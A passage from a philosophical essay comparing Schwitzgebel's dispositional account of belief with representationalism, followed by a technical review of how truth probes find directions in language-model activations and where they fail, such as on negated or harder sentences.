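Here the $b$'s are kinds of behaviour and the $e$'s are kinds of experience. According to the formula, there are states, the $x$'s, that stand in the described relations to one another and to behaviour and experience. We don't need to define each cognitive state separately, so the circularity is not a problem.

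This makes Schwitzgebel's view look much like functionalism, since functionalists also identify mental states by their relations to one another and to behaviour. He calls the cognitive terms "placeholders" and doesn't mind what fills them. Still, the boundary between surface and depth is least clear here, because other people can't readily observe a step in someone's reasoning.

The comparison with personality traits also explains why Schwitzgebel doesn't expect beliefs to be sharply defined. In 2022 a reader asked him about the beliefs that cognitive therapists treat, such as "I'm a loser". He replied that the profile for this belief is vague and ought to be. It might include sometimes saying so, having low ambitions, being unsurprised by another failure and regarding insults as deserved. He designed his account for beliefs like these, which he contrasted with pieces of information, such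 as that Sacramento is the capital of California. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is like the Sacramento example, so it fits representationalism better than most of the beliefs Schwitzgebel has in mind.

### Explaining by pattern

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that dispositions don't explain much, and Schwitzgebel partly agrees. If someone asks why an extravert enjoyed a party, the superficialist has to say something close to "she's an extravert, and extraverts tend to enjoy parties". Or suppose Alyssa is asked for the capital of California and answers "Chicago". A superficialist can say that the answer fits a wider pattern in what she is disposed to say and do, while a representationalist can say that she retrieved the sentence "Chicago is the capital of California" from her memory. Schwitzgebel accepts that the representationalist's explanation would be better if it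 were true.

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone is in a position to know that the representationalists have the right cognitive architecture. In *Superficialism about Belief* he compares cognitive science with astronomy between Copernicus and Newton. Astronomers could predict the path of Mars across the sky, and they had several theories of what moved it, involving a crystalline sphere, magnetic chains attached to the Sun, or a vortex of tiny globules. Someone who defined a planet as a sphere riding in a vortex would have had a deeper definition than someone who pointed to the moving lights in the sky, but a wrong one. Schwitzgebel recommends staying on the surface "until we have the right architecture, and know we have it". He doesn't extend this advice to early vision, where he thinks the behavioural, introspective and physiological evidence already fits together well.

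Schwitzgebel's comparison of belief to planets supports waiting for a structural theory of belief more than it supports superficialism. He superficially defines planets as the things we see in the sky that tend to move in a certain way. This leaves out the Earth, which Copernicus had already counted as a planet. Structural theories helped astronomers decide what was a planet, and a representationalist can expect cognitive science to do the same for belief. The argument also depends on our ignorance of how minds work, so it is weaker for any mind we come to understand. Researchers can record everything a language model computes, which nobody can do with a brain, but such a record is far from a theory of how the model works.

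### A claim about belief and a bet about minds

Schwitzgebel had heard the charge of being unscientific before Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum published it. In 2016, Mandelbaum and Ned Block invited him to their graduate seminar at New York University. As he understood their objection, the best cognitive science treats the mind as using representations, so anyone who wants a scientific theory of belief should be a representationalist. Schwitzgebel accepts that the mind uses representations, and he finds it very plausible, for example, that activity in the primary visual cortex represents the geometry of what a person sees. But he gave three reasons for remaining a dispositionalist about belief.

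One of Schwitzgebel's replies was that dispositionalism and representationalism might be compatible. Perhaps people get the dispositions of a believer by having the right stored representations, in which case representationalists have described how belief is implemented. The two views would then differ about what someone believes only in marginal or imaginary cases. Schwitzgebel thought this reply conceded too much, because it left out his two objections to representationalism.

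Schwitzgebel objected that the mind is probably messier than representationalists suppose. He believes that his daughter is at school today. He also believes that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate (his daughter) is there now, and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas' class. He asked which of these beliefs is stored, if only one is and he derives the others from it. He added that theories of memory and vision, the best-developed parts of cognitive science, are complicated, keep changing and tend not to match everyday psychological categories.

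His other objection was that people attribute beliefs in order to predict and explain what someone will do and experience, not to describe architecture. A theory of belief should therefore put patterns of action and experience first, even if the architecture turns out to be neat.

In 2022 he separated these two objections. The objection about what people care about supports superficialism, a claim about what belief is. No discovery about architecture could refute that claim directly, because a superficialist can accept any architecture that produces the right dispositions. The objection about messiness supports what he calls a guess or bet that minds don't literally store and retrieve contents like "there's beer in the fridge". Scientists could show that this guess is wrong. In a comment on *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019), he called superficialism his primary commitment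 and the guess a secondary one, and said he hadn't decided how far to commit to the guess.

### Aliens and schmelief

Schwitzgebel supports superficialism with the example of an alien called Alpha-1. Alpha-1 says there is beer in the fridge, goes to the fridge when they want a beer, and thinks in inner speech "there's beer in the fridge, yes!" They would feel surprised if the beer were missing. Nobody knows anything about Alpha-1's internal architecture, but Schwitzgebel thinks we already know enough to say that Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge, and that nothing we could learn about that architecture would change this. The case resembles Rudolfo's, but Schwitzgebel explicitly gives Alpha-1 the experiences of a believer as well as the behaviour.

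The opposite case matters more for language models, since a probe might find a believer's inner state in a system that doesn't act like a believer. Schwitzgebel imagines a being whose architecture is as close to ours as possible but that lacks all the dispositions that go with believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. It doesn't avoid buying them, think less of people who wear them, or agree with a friend who calls them ugly. It also isn't hiding its opinion, as an actor preparing for a part might. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to say that this being doesn't find plaid dungarees hideous.

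It is unclear how far someone could have the stored representation without the surface patterns. Mike Roche, a reader of *Superficialism about Belief*, pointed out that if someone lacked the patterns, we would have reason to doubt that they had the representation. The disagreement might then disappear. Schwitzgebel replied that Mandelbaum requires so little for belief that someone can have the representation without the patterns. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) contains his example. Someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, and you reject this as obviously false. On Mandelbaum's theory you believe it anyway, because your mind has stored the representation and it has begun to influence your thinking. On his theory you also believe that dogs are not made of paper. On Schwitzgebel's theory you don't believe that dogs are made of paper, since you have hardly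 any of the dispositions of someone who does.

Most people would probably agree with Schwitzgebel about the dogs. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have said they are willing to give up ordinary intuitions about who believes what, so he also argues that a dispositional concept of belief is useful. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different architecture. We could say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would still want a word for what Trina and Jordan share, and Schwitzgebel proposes "lululieve". We would use this word for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know, and when working out whether either friend would like dungarees for their birthday. He concludes that "lululieve" captures what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

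The example shows that people need a word for the shared pattern, but psychologists might also need one for Trina's architecture. Curry proposed his distinction between everyday beliefs and the inner states that cognitive scientists study in a comment on the 2019 post, and both Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum found it reasonable. Mandelbaum added that he didn't care to define belief as such and was happy to avoid the "lofty metaphysical question" of its nature. He wanted to know whether some state in cognitive science was similar enough to everyday belief to explain why folk psychology works as well as it does. Premise 4 requires more than that, because it is a claim about what believing consists in.

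Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on what ordinary people mean by "belief". Posłajko thinks they mean a stored inner state that causes behaviour, and that the concept needs revising if there are no such states. Schwitzgebel thinks the everyday concept contains both deep and superficial strands, which philosophers can make precise in different ways. He doesn't accept that people reveal a causal theory when they say someone acted "because" of a belief, since "because" can also introduce a non-causal explanation, as when we say a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential.

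### The scientific defence

In 2025 Schwitzgebel replied to the charge that superficialism is unscientific. He doesn't object to research on the architecture behind belief, but he thinks it will produce a science of belief in humans, mammals, or some other biological group. He thinks a general theory of belief should also cover aliens and any conscious AI systems people might build. Even those who doubt that AI systems have beliefs should, in his view, agree that a difference in architecture isn't enough to rule out their having beliefs. He also sees nothing unscientific in studying dispositions without specifying the mechanism, as personality psychologists do.

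The Alpha-1 case is a good reply to psychofunctionalists who take the laws of belief from human psychology. If Alpha-1 didn't obey those laws, they would have to deny that it believed anything, however sensible it was. The case is less effective against a representationalist who requires only some inner state with the content P and a suitable role, whatever the state is made of. Aliens and language models could have such states, and people who look for beliefs inside language models assume that the models might.

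To answer this more relaxed representationalist, Schwitzgebel needs a believer with no such inner state. His example is a being made of solid balsa wood that would always behave outwardly like someone who hates plaid dungarees. He says it would count as a believer on behaviourist and some similar views, but admits that it is presumably physically impossible. If every physically possible believer has to have inner representations, the disagreement concerns only beings that couldn't exist. It would still be a disagreement about what belief is, but it would be harder to see why a scientist should care.

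### The four theses

The bet about architecture needs a definite opponent. Schwitzgebel calls the opposing view "industrial-strength" representationalism and attributes it to Fodor and Mandelbaum. He first listed its commitments in 2019 and gives them in their latest form in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*:

1. Presence: in standard cases, someone believes P only if a representation with the content P is present somewhere in their mind.
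2. Discreteness: in standard cases, the representation is either present in a mental system or absent from it. It isn't 23 per cent present.
3. Kinematics: rational actions come from beliefs and desires causally interacting, in virtue of their specific contents or of inner features that correspond to those contents. Beliefs interact in a similar way to produce new beliefs.
4. Specificity: what produces an action or inference is the activation of particular representations, and not of others with closely related contents.

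Mandelbaum, who holds roughly the position Schwitzgebel attacks, commented in 2019 that Schwitzgebel's description of it was fair and charitable, though he would adjust Kinematics and Specificity. For instance, he isn't sure that there are any desires, and he thinks beliefs might drive action by themselves.

Schwitzgebel offered representationalists three options. They could accept all four theses and bet against recent trends such as deep learning, the method behind language models. They could instead allow that the underlying representations have contents quite unlike "there's beer in the fridge", but then retrieving that content would no longer explain why someone goes to the kitchen. Or they could look for a position in between, which Schwitzgebel expected to have both disadvantages.

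Mandelbaum accepted the theses. He argued that evidence was growing for a language of thought, an inner medium with sentence-like structure, and mentioned a student's dissertation that found it in a wide range of animals, even insects. He agreed that deep learning fits badly with a language of thought, but didn't think deep learning was a model of the human mind, a view he called a statement of faith. He reported that Quilty-Dunn was less sure the two conflict, because it is hard to tell what deep learning systems end up representing.

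If Mandelbaum is right that deep learning is not a model of the human mind, his theory of human belief gains little support from finding truth representations in a language model. Schwitzgebel can't dismiss the comparison between language models and people as easily, because he uses deep learning to illustrate how messy a mind might be. In a comment on *New Paper in Draft* (2023), he doubted that ChatGPT really had beliefs, but agreed with a reader that people may be more like ChatGPT than they think.

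### How much a representation has to be

In 2022 Schwitzgebel considered whether his bet might depend on what counts as storing a representation. A complicated process spread across many neurons might count as storing the content "there's a beer in the fridge", though nobody expects to find those words on a slip of paper in the brain. Representationalists have to say when such a process would count.

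Schwitzgebel thinks the representationalists face a dilemma. They could say that a system stores the representation that there is beer in the fridge whenever it has the dispositions of someone who believes there is. But then they are dispositionalists using misleading language, and they don't disagree with him about anything empirical. Or they could say something specific about how the system must work. The more specific they are, the more easily they could turn out to be wrong, and the less their theory has to do with why people attribute beliefs.

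Representationalists can take the second option without positing inner sentences. Schwitzgebel himself said in 2016 that he liked the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which representations are states whose function is to track or convey information about something else. Such a state need not be anything like a sentence, and a system could have one without having a believer's dispositions, so this notion of representation doesn't reduce to dispositionalism. Claiming that a system has such states is risky only in the way that scientific claims ordinarily are. The dilemma still leaves the question of whether a state of this kind has the particular content P, and Schwitzgebel's two main puzzles about storage are meant to raise that question.

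### A billion beliefs about beer

In *New Paper in Draft*, an excerpt from his chapter for the 2026 Oxford volume *The Nature of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She does so because she believes there is beer in the fridge. But she also believes that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge, and that there is probably beer where her roommate usually puts it. Schwitzgebel imagines that such beliefs can vary in nine independent ways, such as the brand, number and location of the bottles, with ten possible values for each. This gives

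$$10^9 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

candidate beliefs. By Kinematics and Specificity, there must be an exact answer to which of them produced her action. It might be one of them, or 37, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks it is a problem only because of a bad theory. A historian wouldn't expect a single sentence to state the one exact cause of the First World War. Similarly, nobody with a perfect brain scanner should interrupt to say that Cynthia isn't going to the fridge because she believes there is beer there, but because she believes there is Lucky Lager in the door.

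One reader replied that the person with the scanner should say "right" instead of "wrong" and then add the detail about Lucky Lager. Schwitzgebel answered that the four theses imply that the first, everyday explanation is wrong, which is part of his case against them. The reader's version seems more natural, but a representationalist who adopts it has to accept that explanation as true even though no representation with exactly that content was the cause.

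The representationalist's best answer is that Cynthia has one complex representation instead of a billion simple ones. It might be something like a map of the kitchen with the beer marked, blurred to allow for her uncertainty and labelled with what she remembers about the brand. The sentences on Schwitzgebel's list would then be rough descriptions of the map. This idea has some support, since neuroscientists have found brain cells that track location, as another reader noted. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) likewise defends representationalism by appealing to the variety of formats in which people store beliefs.

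Schwitzgebel thinks the map undermines Presence. Cynthia would have no representation with the content "there's beer in the fridge", only one from which she could derive it, and people don't believe everything they could derive from their representations. A map containing a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just by having the map. He also doubts that anyone could hold such a complicated map in working memory. If only part of it becomes active, explaining which part raises the original problem again.

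He then asks where the map would stop. Cynthia also has beliefs about the ketchup in the fridge, the table near the fridge, and the Ikea thirty miles west where someone bought the table. If she has a separate map for each, the representationalist is back to positing billions of closely related representations. If the maps overlap, the representationalist also has to explain how. If they are all parts of one representation of the world, that representation is active whenever she thinks about anything, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieves one belief and combines it with another.

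These objections are stronger against Presence than against Specificity. A shop's computer might have a record with "Lucky Lager" in one field, "4" in another and "door" in a third. People could describe what the record implies in a billion sentences, but there would still be a definite answer to which record and fields the program read. So the number of possible descriptions doesn't make the causal question senseless. Brains may not work like the computer, but only evidence about brains can show that. The example does support Schwitzgebel's objection to Presence, because no field contains "there's beer in the fridge".

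Schwitzgebel avoids the question in his own account by comparing Cynthia's dispositions to a complicated shape. One person may sketch the shape as a belief that there is beer in the fridge, and another as a belief that there is Lucky Lager in the door. Both sketches can be accurate, and which is better depends on what the person sketching wants to show. A dispositionalist can accept that some mechanism gets Cynthia off the couch, and even that it uses representations, without expecting its parts to correspond to the beliefs we attribute to her.

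### Tacit beliefs

Cynthia seems to have endlessly many beliefs about the number of bottles in her fridge, such as that there are fewer than 100 and that there are fewer than 101, just as people do about the number of planets. Representationalists noticed this in the late 1970s and distinguished core beliefs, which people store, from tacit beliefs, which they can quickly derive from core beliefs. If Cynthia has stored "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can derive that there are fewer than five and, since she knows what Lucky Lager is, that there is beer in the fridge.

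Schwitzgebel calls this difficulty the Problem of Tacit Belief, and he thinks the distinction between stored and tacit belief creates another problem. Presence is supposed to describe the standard case of belief. But even if Cynthia stored only one per cent of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would need ten million representations for one small fact about her kitchen. If she stores far fewer than that, tacit belief is the standard case.

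Representationalists could revise Presence to say that someone believes P if they have a stored representation from which they can swiftly derive P. Schwitzgebel replies that this gives people too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, since $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. But most people who know the rule don't seem to believe that 112 isn't divisible by 3 until they do the sum. Before that, they are only disposed to come to believe it. He adds that, on the revised view, someone with contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

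The point about contradictions is easy to answer. A representationalist can count as believed only what the person would actually derive, and people who contradict themselves don't go on to infer just anything. The example of 112 is more serious, but it is also a puzzle for dispositionalists, because someone who knows the rule is already disposed to give the right answer within a second or two. Schwitzgebel has to explain why this isn't enough for belief, and he grants that the line between believing something and being disposed to believe it is fuzzy. This does less damage to his theory, since he expects in-between cases, than to representationalism, which needs a sharp line if Discreteness is to hold.

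Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the simpler answer that people literally believe only what they have stored, which implies that nobody believes anything about 112 before doing the sum. The drawback is that Cynthia may not believe there are fewer than 100 bottles in her fridge, or even that there is beer in it if she has stored only the more detailed fact about Lucky Lager. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can accept this, since they don't expect their theory to match ordinary talk.

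Representationalists still need evidence that some beliefs are stored and others derived. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose measuring how long people take to answer, but Schwitzgebel doubts that this would separate retrieval time from the time it takes to process the words "beer" and "Lucky Lager". Brain scans might show activity in areas associated with inference, but those areas could be active for many other reasons. He concludes that nobody has evidence for a sharp division or is likely to get it with existing methods. This is a good reason not to rely on the distinction yet, but it doesn't show that the distinction is false.

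### Beliefs that come and go slowly

Schwitzgebel also raises in the chapter what he calls the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, which concerns gradual changes of belief and people who only partly fit the profile of a believer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that such a person has contradictory beliefs or only partial access to a stored one. This seems to Schwitzgebel to add nothing. If we say that a man believes both that women are men's intellectual equals and that they are not, he argues, we have to explain in which situations the man acts on each belief, and that explanation is already a dispositional description. He allows that the man might turn out to have contradictory representations, "but representation is not belief".

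Schwitzgebel thinks the difference matters to developmental psychologists, who disagree about when children come to know, for example, that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. Some think the tests that children pass only when older are too demanding, and others think the tests they pass early are too easy. If knowing this meant storing a representation, there might be a correct age for each child, and only some of the tests would give it. If it is a pattern of dispositions that children build up unevenly over months or years, equally good tests should give different ages.

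Representationalists may be able to give up discreteness more easily than Schwitzgebel suggests, however. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that even a representationalism like Fodor's can allow belief to come in degrees. His proposal appeals to people's dispositions to form representations, so it borrows partly from dispositionalism.

### What would change Schwitzgebel's mind

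Schwitzgebel has given different answers about what a successful theory of the mind's architecture would do to his view. In 2016 he imagined that cognitive scientists might one day be able to point to a particular structure and say that this is what you have if you believe that your daughter is at school. He wrote that this would be exciting and added, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism."

In 2019 Schwitzgebel was less willing to give up his view than he was in 2022. He thought it implausible that most beliefs work as Fodor and Mandelbaum think, and said that even if they do, superficialism could still be true and we shouldn't define belief that way. In 2022 he conceded that if Mandelbaum's theory were "architecturally perfect" it would create "a new reference magnet" for the word "belief". A reference magnet is a kind of thing so natural that a word tends to refer to it even if people's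 use of the word doesn't pick it out exactly. "Gold", for instance, refers to a chemical element, although people have often applied the word to other shiny yellow stones. Similarly, if a theory of stored representations were perfect, "belief" might refer to those representations even if people's use of the word didn't match them exactly.

In his 2016 promise, Schwitzgebel concedes more than his other arguments require. Even if scientists found a structure in every human believer, Alpha-1 might lack it, and Schwitzgebel would still want to say that Alpha-1 believed there was beer in the fridge. His 2022 concession fits his position better. He defends superficialism largely by arguing that it makes "belief" a more useful word, and a word's usefulness depends partly on what else there is to name. So although no architecture could contradict superficialism, a simple, well-understood one could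 make another definition of belief more attractive.

In both remarks Schwitzgebel was thinking of human minds. In 2016 he asked for the discovery of a structure that goes with one particular belief, and in 2022 for the discovery that Mandelbaum's whole theory is true. A marker that a language model attached to every sentence it treated as true would not be enough for either, because it would be the same for the sentence about the beer in the fridge as for the one about the daughter at school.

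## What truth probes detect

Premise 1 of the argument against dispositionalism is that language models have internal states that represent whether a proposition is true. Since 2022 researchers have found many directions in activation space along which true and false sentences separate. They disagree about how general these directions are and whether the directions track truth.

### Finding a truth direction

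The simplest method uses only averages. Researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record the activation at one layer. They usually take it at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then average the activations of the true sentences, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

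The vector $\theta$ is the truth direction. A new sentence with activation $h$ gets the score

$$s = \theta \cdot (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the training activations. The probe classifies the sentence as true if the score is positive. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Here are some invented ones:

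| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (3, 4) |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (−1, −4) |
| Tokyo is in France. | false | (−3, −2) |

The activations for the true sentences average (2, 3) and those for the false ones average (−2, −3), so $\theta$ is (4, 6) and the overall average is (0, 0). Suppose that "Madrid is in Spain" has the activation (2, 2). Its score is 4 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 20, so the probe classifies it as true. If "Madrid is in Peru" has the activation (−2, −1), its score is −14, and the probe classifies it as false.

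This method assumes that the true and false training sentences differ, on average, only in truth. If most of the true ones were about Europe, $\theta$ would partly be a direction for Europe.

A logistic probe finds its direction by training. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a sentence is true is

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

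Training adjusts $w$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. This assumes a flat boundary can divide the two groups and the labels are correct. Training will also use any other feature that helps reproduce the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression will tilt $w$ away from the direction in which the model encodes truth, and the probe will still classify well.

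Because both methods rely on labels, a high score means that the probe's outputs match the researchers' labels, which may differ from the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his opinions.

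### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem with a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They take yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and answer each one both ways, which gives a text $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and a text $x_i^-$ ending in "No". From each activation they subtract the average for texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't just tell "Yes" from "No". They then train a probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

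$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from giving every answer a probability of one half, which would also make the first term small. The formula doesn't use the labels. But CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

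CCS assumes that truth behaves consistently under negation and that few other features inside a model do. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that the formula itself doesn't support the second assumption, because a probe can get a perfect score by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana". Let $b_i$ be 1 if question $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x_i^+) = b_i$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - b_i$. The first term is then $[b_i - b_i]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.

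In practice, CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes it as an implicit assumption of CCS that this feature will be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asking Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether each review was positive. CCS probes could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them sorted the texts perfectly by their last word. A logistic probe trained with labels could still tell the reviews apart, so the activations did contain the information, but nothing in the CCS objective favours it over other features.

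### The trouble with "not"

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a logistic probe trained with labels. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. This did little to reduce most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. They concluded that a probe might recover what a model has learned even when the model's output is wrong.

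Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell wanted a probe that didn't depend on subject matter. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on activations from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, using labelled sentences on five topics, and tested it on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA-30B, where they classified between 69 and 97 per cent of sentences correctly, depending on the topic.

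Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to some of the test sentences. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82 per cent to about 40. Including negated sentences about companies in the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent. CCS was only 50 to 57 per cent accurate on simple sentences and their negations, usually because the probe had learned to detect the negation.

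An accuracy of 40 per cent is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe was tracking something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this might be how closely two words are associated. Suppose that in the invented example the first number in each activation represents truth and the second represents the association between the city and the country. "Madrid is not in Peru" is true, but Madrid and Peru are only weakly associated, so its activation might be (2, −3). With $\theta$ = (4, 6), it scores 8 − 18 = −10, and the probe classifies it as false. The false sentence "Madrid is not in Spain", with activation (−2, 3), scores 10 and is classified as true.

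Training on both kinds of sentence fixes this. If half of the training set consists of negated sentences like these, the true sentences average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0). The difference between these averages gives a new direction, (4, 0), which does not depend on association and classifies all the Madrid sentences correctly. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved probes for the LLaMA-2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 per cent accurate on claims about what Spanish words mean. Probes for the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, generalised less well.

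*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the negation problem geometrically. It reports that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true sentences from false ones however they are phrased. The other, the polarity direction, separates them correctly when they are plain but reverses them when they are negated, as association does in the example. A probe trained only on plain sentences finds a mixture of the two directions. An early summary of the paper reported that a classifier based on this finding correctly classified 94 per cent of simple statements and 95 per cent of more realistic lies.

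### Harder sentences and different instructions

Most of these early studies tested one layer of a model, using sentences that need no working out. In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues extended this work with six kinds of sentence about cities, from simple ones like "The city of Paris is in France" to harder ones like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," and three kinds of equation, with one, two or three operations. They trained a probe for each kind of sentence at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the work on three other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

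They report their results as AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the sentences well but scores the false ones higher.

A probe trained on plain sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated sentences. It got both kinds right only in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the general truth direction and the polarity direction each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing. This supports premise 1, because it suggests that the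 model first represents cues in the wording and later represents something closer to truth.

Probes did worse on sentences harder than those they were trained on. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Another, trained to check whether two cities are in a given country, scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think difficulty may also explain why the truth directions in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) carried over well to simple logical variants of a sentence but less well to exam and trivia questions.

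The failure on the five-city lists is stronger evidence against premise 1 than the failure on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the arithmetic questions. A person who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without doing the sum has no belief about whether it is correct, and a model that hasn't computed the answer may have nothing for a probe to find. But the score of 0.82 shows that a linear probe could read information about the five-city lists from the model. The probe from the easier task missed that information, so the model doesn't seem to mark both kinds of sentence in the same way.

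The truth directions also depended on instructions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Some probes also generalised better with the question. Those trained on equations with two operations had transferred only weakly to simple facts about cities without it, but averaged 0.96 with it. Perhaps models don't fully evaluate a sentence unless they are asked about it, much as people can read a sentence without considering whether it is true.

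### When the model knows less

If a truth direction reflects what a model has learned, it should work better on facts the model knows. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined this in July with 14 small models. He used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one activation from the other, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. He read each activation at the full stop that ended the sentence. Without the full stop, the last token would have been "star" or "planet", and the probe could have picked up the word itself.

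In Qwen2.5-1.5B this direction scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, and a logistic probe scored 0.989. On CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32 per cent of a sample of those facts. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the direction's score fell to 0.638, while the logistic probe's slipped only to 0.841.

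Vicidomini's evidence doesn't establish his conclusion that truth is concentrated in one direction when a model knows a fact and spread over more dimensions when it doesn't. He compares the score of a logistic probe with the score from the direction in which true and false sentences differ most. Both methods project each activation onto a single direction, so a gap between their scores can only show that the second method's direction isn't the best one for sorting true sentences from false ones. He also reports that the gap shrinks as knowledge grows within each model family, but in the Gemma and Granite families, the model that knew more had the larger gap.

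In his figures for three versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the truth directions scored higher in models that completed more of the CounterFact sample. The models completed 32, 38 and 40 per cent of the sample, and their truth directions scored 0.790, 0.831 and 0.844. The models are the same size and processed the same sentences, so neither size nor the wording of the test can explain the increase. We would expect such an increase if the probes were detecting something that depends on the model's own knowledge. However, three models are a small sample, and the two Gemma models don't fit the pattern.

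### Why a model would learn to track truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that language models learn to mark sentences as true or false, without being trained to, because false statements tend to occur together. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next. They checked whether falsehoods occur together in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event definitely happened or definitely didn't. Only 2.1 per cent of the events definitely hadn't happened, but two events from the same article were both in this group about twice as often as expected by chance.

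Ravfogel and colleagues built a miniature version of this situation. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of two facts, such as France's capital followed by Churchill's nationality. In a proportion $\rho$ of the sequences both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are very many possible answers, working out which kind of sequence it is reading lowers the model's average prediction error on the second answer by

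$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is largest, at one bit, when half of the sequences are true.

In their main experiment 99 per cent of the sequences were true, so the gain was small, but the model still learned to make the distinction. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training data. After about 7,500 batches a truth direction appeared, and the model became less confident of the correct second answer when the first had been wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model retrieves the answer it has memorised and compares it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a mismatch does. A later step rescales all the vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction.

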